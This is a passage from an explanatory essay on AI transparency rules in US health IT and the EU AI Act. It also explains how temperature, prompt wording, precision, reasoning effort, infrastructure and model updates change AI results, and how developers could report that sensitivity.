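The requirement comes from HTI-1, a rule that ONC (2024), the health department's office for information technology, issued as part of its certification programme for medical records software. Certification is voluntary, but certified products support care in more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of doctors' offices, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. If a certified product includes a predictive tool, its developer must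 give users access to 31 "source attributes". These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and its known risks and limits (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Developers must also manage the risks of the tools they supply.

HTI-1 therefore covers most of what a careful hospital would ask. A committee choosing a sepsis alert could look up its measured performance, its inappropriate uses and how the developer validated it. If that validation covered only adults, the committee could keep the alert out of the children's ward. ONC originally estimated that disclosure would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would pick more sensitive models.

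In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the whole requirement. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposed rule known as HTI-5, gives several reasons. ONC had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed a source attribute. It had also found no research showing that disclosure had improved hospitals' choice of AI tools or led them to remove bad ones. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. They also objected that the rule applied to certified software while other technology companies sold similar tools without it. ONC also cited President Trump's order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

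The evidence about readers fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's findings on contracts and licences, and ONC was right to take it seriously, but it is weaker than it sounds. The rule had been in force for less than a year, and there is little reason to expect a hospital to publish a record of who opened a menu. The report that clinicians don't use the information came in April 2025, little more than three months after the requirement began, from a trade association whose members must pay to provide it.

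ONC may also have been looking for the wrong readers. When ONC finalised HTI-1, Healthcare Dive described the rule as giving access to "a limited set of identified users". A nurse on a night shift has no time to read 31 attributes, but a purchasing committee does, and one committee can protect thousands of patients. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, some for this reason. The objection about unequal treatment is fairer, but it supports extending the rule to everyone as much as abolishing it. ONC says it lacks the authority to extend the rule.

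ONC finalised HTI-5 in October 2026 and kept the removal. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule drops 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven more. One of the seven is decision support, which loses both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the expected savings for the whole rule as $1.55 billion, so the figure doesn't show what the source attributes cost.

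The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress. From then on, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to write them into its contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the seller offers.

Useful facts about failures can also come from outside the developer. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. So reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the software hadn't. A doctor who knows this has good reason to press for a human review. Nonalgorithmic notes that the records became public only because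 the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for them.

### Article 13 of the AI Act

The European Union is slowly moving in the opposite direction. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that deployers can understand. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices, but probably not the engineer's assistant.

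The instructions have to cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe risks from foreseeable misuse and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. A general disclaimer wouldn't meet these requirements, and neither would reporting an overall accuracy of 96% if the provider knew the system was failing one group. Like the source attributes, this information goes first to the organisation that buys the system, so the nurse who sees the alert depends on her hospital to pass it on.

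Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The leasing industry association Leaseurope says the requirements for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. An EU hospital that buys a sepsis alert in 2027 will have to rely on medical device law and its own questions to the seller to find out which patients the alert misses.

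## How small changes of settings alter results

Sensitivity is how much results change when a setting changes and the task stays the same. The assistant got 18 of 30 timber joints right (60%) with one prompt, one temperature and one computer set-up. The company that sells it to the engineer may use different settings, and the 60% may then no longer hold.

Researchers mostly measure sensitivity with average scores, which can hide changes in individual answers. If a new setting turns ten right answers out of 100 into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the score stays the same even though 20 answers have changed. That may not matter to someone comparing two models, but an engineer using a model to choose one bracket needs to know how often individual answers change.

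### Temperature

A language model gives each possible next fragment of text a raw score. The surrounding software converts these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of fragment i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible fragments. Suppose the assistant is about to name one of three brackets, with scores of 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1. They add up to 12.87, so A has a probability of 7.39/12.87, or about 57%. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the software takes the exponentials, which widens the gaps:

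| Temperature | Bracket A | Bracket B | Bracket C | Chance that two runs name different brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 41% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% | 54% |
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% | 62% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the fragment with the highest score instead. In theory, the assistant then names A every time. If B is the correct bracket, that is worse than temperature 1, where it would name B about a third of the time.

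At most points in a real answer, one fragment scores clearly higher than the others, so temperature matters mainly at the few points where the top scores are close. This may be why average results often change very little. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) used Qwen3-32B, an open model, to grade how other models used software tools. Across 3,771 records, its results differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0.

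A model can give different answers to the same question even when the prompt and settings stay the same. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put each question to four open models, five times each, with identical prompts and settings. In 42.3% of cases, the five runs produced more than one answer. But scoring the majority answer instead of averaging all five runs changed accuracy by less than one point on average.

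### Wording and format of the prompt

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only details of prompt formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and measured how widely accuracy varied. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), open models could be highly sensitive to these changes when the prompt contained a few worked examples. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best.

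Part of the effect came from the way researchers scored the answers. Older test software often looks for a fixed pattern, such as a letter after the word "Answer", or compares the probabilities of a few fixed replies. A model that gives the right answer but words it differently gets no credit. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 prompt templates. With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates on one science test, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. For mathematics, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those from the language model judge.

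Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust than people had believed. Their evidence is strong for average scores. But they also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test, and the answers from the 12 templates were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions. The figure was 88% on a test of short factual questions and 52% on GPQA, a difficult science test. So for more than one question in four, the choice of template could decide whether the answer was right. Temperature can't explain this, because the researchers always took the highest-scoring token.

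A model used as a judge also has a prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the judge's sensitivity to that prompt instead of assuming there is none. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two OpenAI models the same ten pairs of answers under two equivalent judging prompts. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both prompts for eight of the pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten pairs is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking one against a known solution, as Hua and colleagues' judge did. In *AgentJudgeBench*, changing the format of the judging prompt changed results by more than five points for one combination of judge and model, far more than temperature did. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, differed for another combination.

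#### When the output has to fit a format

Mehta asked for the same answers in five formats, from plain text to JSON, a strict format that other programs can read. The choice of format changed Phi-4's accuracy by 76 points on average across seven tests, but changed Qwen-2.5-72B's by only two. When the prompt asked for JSON and nothing else, Phi-4 usually put extra formatting marks in front of it. The test software could then read only 2.8% of its answers, and its accuracy fell to 0.7%. (Mehta also capped answers at 24 fragments, which left little room for the format that asked for reasoning first.)

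Whether this is an artefact depends on what the answer is used for. A person reading it would ignore the stray marks, but drawing software that accepts only strict JSON could not read the assistant's choice of bracket, which is a real failure. That failure is easy to notice because the software will probably report an error, whereas the wrong choice of bracket in valid JSON would go straight into the drawing.

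Closed models seem to be less affected by having to use a particular format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that most of them lose little or no accuracy, according to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). A deployer can also use software to block any output that breaks the format. This guarantees readable answers, but it lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points in a study by Ray (2026) that the same paper cites.

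#### Typos and paraphrases in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with prompts altered in ways that didn't change the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of the models lost on average over six multiple-choice tests. Each figure is for the most damaging change of its kind, so a typical change lowers accuracy less.

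| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing, missing or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at either end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray punctuation badly affected the small Llama model but hardly affects the two commercial models. Typos still affect them, so an engineer typing on a phone at a building site should probably reread her question before sending it. The low figures for paraphrases may understate the effect of rewording, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language may have made the questions easier.

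They also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Some questions are simply hard for a model, while others it gets right or wrong depending on the wording. If p is the share of wordings for which the model answers a question correctly, then:

- the part due to wording is the average of p(1 − p) over all questions
- the part due to difficulty is the variance of p between questions

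Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right under every wording, 20 wrong under every wording, and the other 20 right half the time. The variance due to wording is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the variance due to difficulty is 0.16, so wording accounts for 0.05/0.21, or 24% of the total. Romanou and colleagues found that this share was more than about 25% for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open ones. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance variation between runs. A single kind of change to the prompts also altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

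*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports more reassuring results. Ku gave eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor with a set method, and the third asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively, and Claude Opus 4's scores were equally steady.

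The two results are compatible. Ku's questions had no typos, and the models scored nearly 99%, which left little room for variation. Ku also let GPT-5 reason normally, whereas Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. Reasoning may therefore protect against changes in wording, though probably not much against typos. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step through prompts with errors, its average loss fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

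#### Hidden instructions

Small edits to the deployer's hidden instructions can change results too. *MemToC* (2026) tested what models do when the output of a tool, such as a search engine, contradicts what they learned in training. Removing a neutral sentence from the prompt, which said that the model couldn't call the tool again, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 9.3 points less likely to follow the tool when the tool was right. If the engineer's assistant looks up load ratings in a database, a deployer who tidies up the instructions could make it ignore the database more often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a small, older model, so the size of the effect may be different in the latest models.

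Instructions can also become outdated when the deployer switches to a new model version. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, covers instructions written for earlier models.

### Rounding, batches and numerical precision

Temperature zero should make a model repeat itself exactly, but in practice it often doesn't. The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits:

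- (1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010

A language model does a huge number of additions for every fragment it writes, and doing them in a different order changes the final scores very slightly. This usually has no effect because one fragment scores well above the others, but *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the word changed. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the same question with a different hardware or batch configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software picked the more probable word each time, so the two answers continued from different text.

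#### Why the order changes

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects the common explanation that a language model's outputs for the same input vary in ordinary use because a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

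A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. The fastest way to divide the additions among the server's processors depends on that size. The engineer's recommendation can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though the server keeps their text separate from hers.

To measure the effect, the lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight.

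The lab then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new code is slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on this work. Deployers can therefore choose repeatable answers if they run their own model, but if they rent one over the internet, they depend on what the provider offers.

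#### How many digits to keep

Rounding matters less when the computer keeps more digits. Most developers run models in the 16-bit format BF16, which stores between two and three significant digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 stores about seven. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

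The nine-point difference amounts to about three problems, because the competition has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only about one point. The text of the answers varied far more than the scores. In BF16, more than 90% of the model's answers to those 500 problems diverged somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Models that don't write out long reasoning varied less, presumably because a short answer has fewer near-ties.

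FP32 takes twice the memory and time, which few deployers will accept. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as stable. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a fix that slows the model by less than 4% on one type of chip with small batches. This fix makes the answers at different precisions agree more often but doesn't guarantee that they will match.

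#### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at four. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights.

Unlike the batch effect, the effect of quantization doesn't vary with traffic. A quantized model uses the same altered weights for every request, so its mistakes can repeat exactly. Yuan and colleagues changed the precision of the calculations but didn't test quantized weights, so their figures don't show how much quantization reduces accuracy. The reduction depends on the model, the method and the task. If two companies sell access to the same open model, one in 16 bits and the other in four, the engineer can't assume that a test of the first applies to the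 second, particularly for timber, where the assistant was already weak.

### Reasoning effort and token limits

Deployers can choose how much reasoning many current models do before answering. More reasoning uses more tokens, which takes more time and money. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings on a broad collection of tests. The model scored 58 at the lowest setting and 66 at the highest, where it wrote 11 times as much text. At the second-highest setting, it scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 at the highest.

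Eight points is a large difference at this level. At its lowest setting, Fable 5.1 scored below the model it replaced, Claude Fable 5, which scored 62 at its highest setting. A deployer that advertises an assistant "powered by Fable 5.1" could be using either its lowest or its highest setting.

The effect depends heavily on the task. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on one set of visual puzzles at both high and maximum effort. On a harder set, it scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum. Ku found that switching reasoning off lowered the accuracy of leading models by up to eight points, mostly on logical reasoning rather than reading comprehension. So an assistant on low effort might be good at finding a clause in the timber code but much worse at working out whether it applies to a particular joint.

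Published scores often come from settings that few deployers would pay for. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the November 2026 model scores 65 at maximum effort, with each task taking 44 minutes and costing $26.54. An engineer waiting for a bracket design is unlikely to get that much reasoning time. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index, so this score isn't comparable with Fable 5.1's.

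A token limit can also cut off an answer. Terminal-Bench's testers found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of tokens or time on their test of command-line work. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The testers had left Sonnet 5's 128,000-token output setting off and say that turning it on might have helped, so some of the failures may reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

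### The software and machines around the model

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, open files and try again when something fails. That software can matter as much as the choice of model. On Snorkel AI's version of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.9% with the program Terminus 2 and 65.8% with Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets nearly the same score with both programs, so a deployer can't assume that the better program for one version of a model will be better for the next.

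The memory available to each task can also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes six runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks, changing only the resources available to each task. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no resource limit than at the strictest setting, where the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory. The difference was statistically significant.

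Giving models up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that level let models use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large collection of standard software. This worked with plenty of memory, but under the strict limit the computer ran out of memory before the model had written any of its own code. A model that wrote the mathematics from scratch could succeed under either limit.

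The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic, but didn't measure this. It recommends scepticism about any lead of less than three points unless both models ran under the same documented conditions. Anthropic sells one of the models on these leaderboards, but the advice applies to its own narrow leads too.

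The people who run Terminal-Bench have since acted on these findings. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), they changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, and scores rose most where failures had come from outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or badly specified tasks. Snorkel AI's figures show that Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code gained 12.1 points between the two versions, although the model had not changed. For version 4.0, they used Anthropic's method to set resource limits that don't affect the results, and gave every task eight hours.

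Some products also switch models partway through. When a safety filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5.1, an Opus model takes over. In Artificial Analysis's test, these Opus models wrote about 4% of the text. For the earlier Fable 5, the fallback handled about 8% of tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that testers could either allow the fallback or count the refusal as a failure. Testers who choose differently will publish different scores for the same model.

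### Random seeds and underspecification

Concern about arbitrary choices began with model training, before chat assistants existed. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, it can determine a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. A deployer can't change the seed without retraining the model, so it isn't a setting in the sense used here, but it raises the same question of how much a result depends on an arbitrary choice.

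In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained software ten times to control a simulated running animal, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different methods. A researcher who had run only one of the groups could easily have reported an improvement that was due to luck.

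D'Amour and colleagues described a subtler problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the developer's tests but behave differently elsewhere. One example was software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Models that differed only in their random seed performed about equally well on the usual images, but their performance varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

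The engineer's assistant could have the same problem. The developer might have trained it twice, found that both versions scored 97.5% on steel, and released the one that finished first. The two versions' earthquake advice could still differ considerably. If nobody tested either version on earthquake loads, the developer would not know, because the steel score does not measure this.

### A different phrase or a different bracket

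Many of the differences between runs are harmless. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. Counting every change of wording would give 80 different answers, even though the differences might not have changed what any reader did. "Two 12 mm bolts" and "a pair of M12 bolts" also mean the same thing to the engineer, while "two 10 mm bolts" looks almost identical but could give her a weaker joint. A useful measurement of sensitivity therefore has to compare the decisions that answers lead to and ignore their phrasing.

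*When Stability Fails* (2026) tested how small changes in a prompt's wording affect results in genetics. It gave language models the same experimental data and two prompts with nearly the same meaning, each asking for a ranked list of 20 genes. Some models gave almost identical lists for both prompts, while others gave two lists with very few genes in common. A laboratory relying on one of the latter models would have spent its money on different experiments depending on which prompt it used.

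Each prompt could still give very stable results when the researchers repeated it. The engineer might therefore ask the same question several times, get the same answer, and trust it even though it depends on her wording. Repetition is a good test of the randomness that temperature adds. With the three brackets from earlier, five runs at temperature 1 have about a 93% chance of producing at least two different recommendations, and at temperature 0.5 the chance is still about 80%. But to test the effect of her wording, she has to rephrase the question, perhaps by describing the joint from the other side or listing the loads in a different order.

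Even then, the assistant may repeat the same mistake however she asks.

### Which settings the engineer can see

The engineer controls the wording of her question. In a typical product, other people or the server's software determine nearly everything else:

| Setting | Who usually determines it | What the engineer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Her question | The engineer | All of it |
| Hidden instructions | The deployer | Nothing |
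| Temperature | The deployer | Nothing |
| Reasoning effort | The deployer or the agent software, sometimes the user | The level, if the product has a menu for it |
| Model version | The deployer | A name, which may cover several settings |
| Precision and quantization | Whoever runs the model | Only what they publish |
| Batch size | The server, according to traffic | Nothing |
| Memory and time limits | The deployer | Perhaps an error message |

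The deployer doesn't see every setting either. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that some agent programs fix or adjust the reasoning effort themselves, and that a user or tester can't correct this or even detect it. A deployer that rents a model also can't see the batch size and may not know the precision.

Of the eight models Ku tested, the five open ones gave deployers the full text of their reasoning, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only a summary. Deployers could switch reasoning off only for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. If the engineer asks why Tuesday's bracket differs from Monday's, the company can check whether anyone changed the instructions, the temperature or the effort level. If nobody did, the cause may have been the number of other people using the server, and the company probably has no record of that.

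## Reporting sensitivity and announcing changes

Even without a record of its server traffic, the company can measure how much the assistant's answers vary with the settings, publish the result, and tell the engineer when it changes something she relies on.

### Sampling error, spread and flips

Suppose the developer tests the assistant on 400 difficult joints and it gets 320 right, or 80%. A different 400 joints would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how different:

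SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number of joints. Statisticians usually quote a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the result is 80%, give or take about four points.

That margin covers the choice of joints but not the choice of settings. So the developer tests the same 400 joints with five prompt formats and gets scores of 76%, 79%, 80%, 82% and 83%. The average is still 80%, and the spread, measured by the standard deviation, is about 2.7 points. Testing more joints would shrink the sampling error but might do little to narrow the spread between formats.

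Neither number shows how many individual answers changed. Suppose the assistant got 280 joints right under all five formats and 60 wrong under all five. For the remaining 60 joints, or 15%, whether the answer was right depended on the format.

A developer should publish all of these figures, because one can be small while another is large. Here are three invented tests, each with two prompt formats:

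| Test | Sampling error | Gap between formats | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 joints, with the same 24 right under both formats | ±14 points | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 joints, 90% right under one format and 70% under the other | Under ±1 point | 20 points | At least 20% |
| 10,000 joints, 80% right under both formats, but no failures in common | Under ±1 point | 0 | 40% |

A big gap between two scores means that many answers changed, since a score can't fall by 20 points unless at least 20% of the answers change.

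### Error bars

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) complains that language models' scores on question-and-answer tests often come without a margin of error. Miller wants developers to report the number of questions and the standard error next to every score.

The simple formula assumes the questions are independent. If the 400 joints came from only ten buildings, one misunderstanding about a building could cause dozens of failures, and the true margin would be much wider than four points. Miller found this problem in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

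Some of the error comes from the model's randomness, and a developer can reduce that part by asking each question several times. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, Miller calculates that asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

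Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless the developer wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions from one in three to certainty. At normal temperature the model would average 67%. At zero it would always pick the likelier answer and score 75%, but a customer whose product runs at normal temperature would still get 67%.

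When two versions answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Suppose a new version of the assistant gets 336 of the 400 joints right, four points more than the old one. If the developer treats the two scores as unrelated, the margin on the difference is about ±5.3 points, so the improvement could be luck. But if the new version got 24 joints right that the old one got wrong, and 8 wrong that the old one got right, a question-by-question comparison gives a margin of only ±2.7 points, and the improvement is probably real. The developer needs both counts to calculate this margin, so it might as well publish them.

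### Several prompts, and how many tries

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models on 39 tasks, using thousands of reworded instructions. In one task, changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model, by 46 points on average. The same change lowered the accuracy of a smaller model from the same family by 28 points. These models are old, and newer ones vary much less, so the paper's method is now more useful than its specific results.

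They argue that the right summary depends on who needs it. A deployer that puts every question into one fixed template should look at the maximum, meaning the score with the best prompt, and confirm it on fresh questions. A developer describing a model in general should report the average. For a product where users write their own prompts, Mizrahi and colleagues combine the two:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

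The assistant's maximum is 0.83 and its average is 0.80, so its combined score is 0.83 × 0.97, or about 0.81. On a rhyming task, the open model Falcon had a maximum of 0.74 but an average of only 0.17, so anyone who saw only its best result would have badly overestimated it. Its combined score is about 0.32.

The engineer writes her own questions, so she has little use for the maximum. She might care most about the minimum, 76%, which none of these measures reports.

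The maximum also depends on how many prompts someone tried. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge and colleagues, proposes reporting the expected best result for a given number of tries. The method was designed for settings chosen before training, but the arithmetic also works for prompts:

expected best of n tries = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of formats that scored v or less. A deployer that picks one of the five formats at random can expect a score of 80%. It can expect 81.4% if it tries two and keeps the better one, and 82.5% if it tries five and keeps the best. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that this estimate tends to be too low and derives an unbiased one. Here, 82.5% is too low because a deployer that tried all five formats would be sure to find the one that scores 83%.

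The number of tries can even determine which method does better. When Dodge and colleagues compared two ways of classifying film reviews, a simple statistical method did better with fewer than ten tries and a neural network did better with more. A developer that spent a month perfecting its prompt should say so, because a customer who has only an afternoon will probably get a lower score.

Newer proposals would make much of this routine. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) sets a minimum standard for research on AI in software engineering. It requires a measure of stability over repeated runs, a confidence interval for each main result, and the model's exact version and provider. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends publishing the spread between prompts directly, because model size did not predict that spread among the ten small models in its audit. It also suggests keeping the full text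 of the answers so others can rescore them under different rules.

### A sensitivity statement for the assistant

The developer could put its results into a paragraph like this one (the figures are invented):

> In November 2026 we tested version 2.3 on 400 difficult joints, each from a different building, using five wordings of each question and the product's usual temperature and reasoning effort. The assistant was right 80% of the time on average, and between 76% and 83% depending on the wording. On similar joints, the average could be about four percentage points higher or lower. For 60 joints, the assistant was right under some wordings and wrong under others. For another 60, it was wrong under every wording. We have not tested other temperatures or effort levels.

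The engineer doesn't need most of this while she is working, so the company could shorten it to a note beside the answer: "In our tests, rewording the question changed whether the answer was right for about one difficult joint in seven. Ask again in different words, and calculate the joint by hand if the answers disagree." The longer version should still be one click away, partly because it includes the 60 joints that the assistant got wrong however the testers worded the question.

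The date and version number matter because the statement stops being reliable as soon as the company changes the model.

### When a more accurate update makes the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) describes a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions, even though the new version is more accurate overall.

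They measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version of the engineer's assistant gets 80 joints right out of 100, the new one gets 85, and 65 of these are the same joints:

compatibility = 65 / 80 ≈ 0.81

The old version got 80 of 100 joints right, and the new version gets 85. The new version fixed all 20 of the old failures but broke 15 joints, so it keeps 65 of the 80 earlier correct results, a compatibility score of 0.81. This is the lowest possible score for these two accuracies, even though it sounds respectable, because two versions that get 80 and 85 right out of 100 must have at least 65 in common. Anyone who publishes a compatibility score should therefore publish both accuracies with it.

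Suppose the 20 old failures were all in timber and the engineer had learned to calculate timber joints by hand, so none of the assistant's mistakes reached her drawings. After the update, she still calculates timber joints by hand, though the assistant now gets them right, and she accepts its answers on steel, 15 of which are wrong.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with an online game. Paid players had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice lost 16. Players could also choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could make money only by learning which objects, such as blue squares, Marvin might get wrong.

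Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got a new Marvin that was right 85% of the time. Players did better than before if it made no new kinds of mistake, but if it did, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn its weak points. At the same rates of pay, the engineer would have earned $3.20 on her 100 joints before the update and, with the same habits, 20 cents after it (65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20).

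The game probably exaggerates the danger for professionals. The researchers designed it so that no player could know anything about the objects, whereas a structural engineer might notice that a steel bracket looks too thin. But she wouldn't lose points straight after a mistake, so she could take much longer than the players to discover that anything had changed.

Retraining can unintentionally produce very incompatible versions. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting which hospital patients would die. The second version was always better overall, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. When they added a penalty for new mistakes during training, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but raising compatibility close to 1 could reduce it considerably.

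### Flips between versions of a language model

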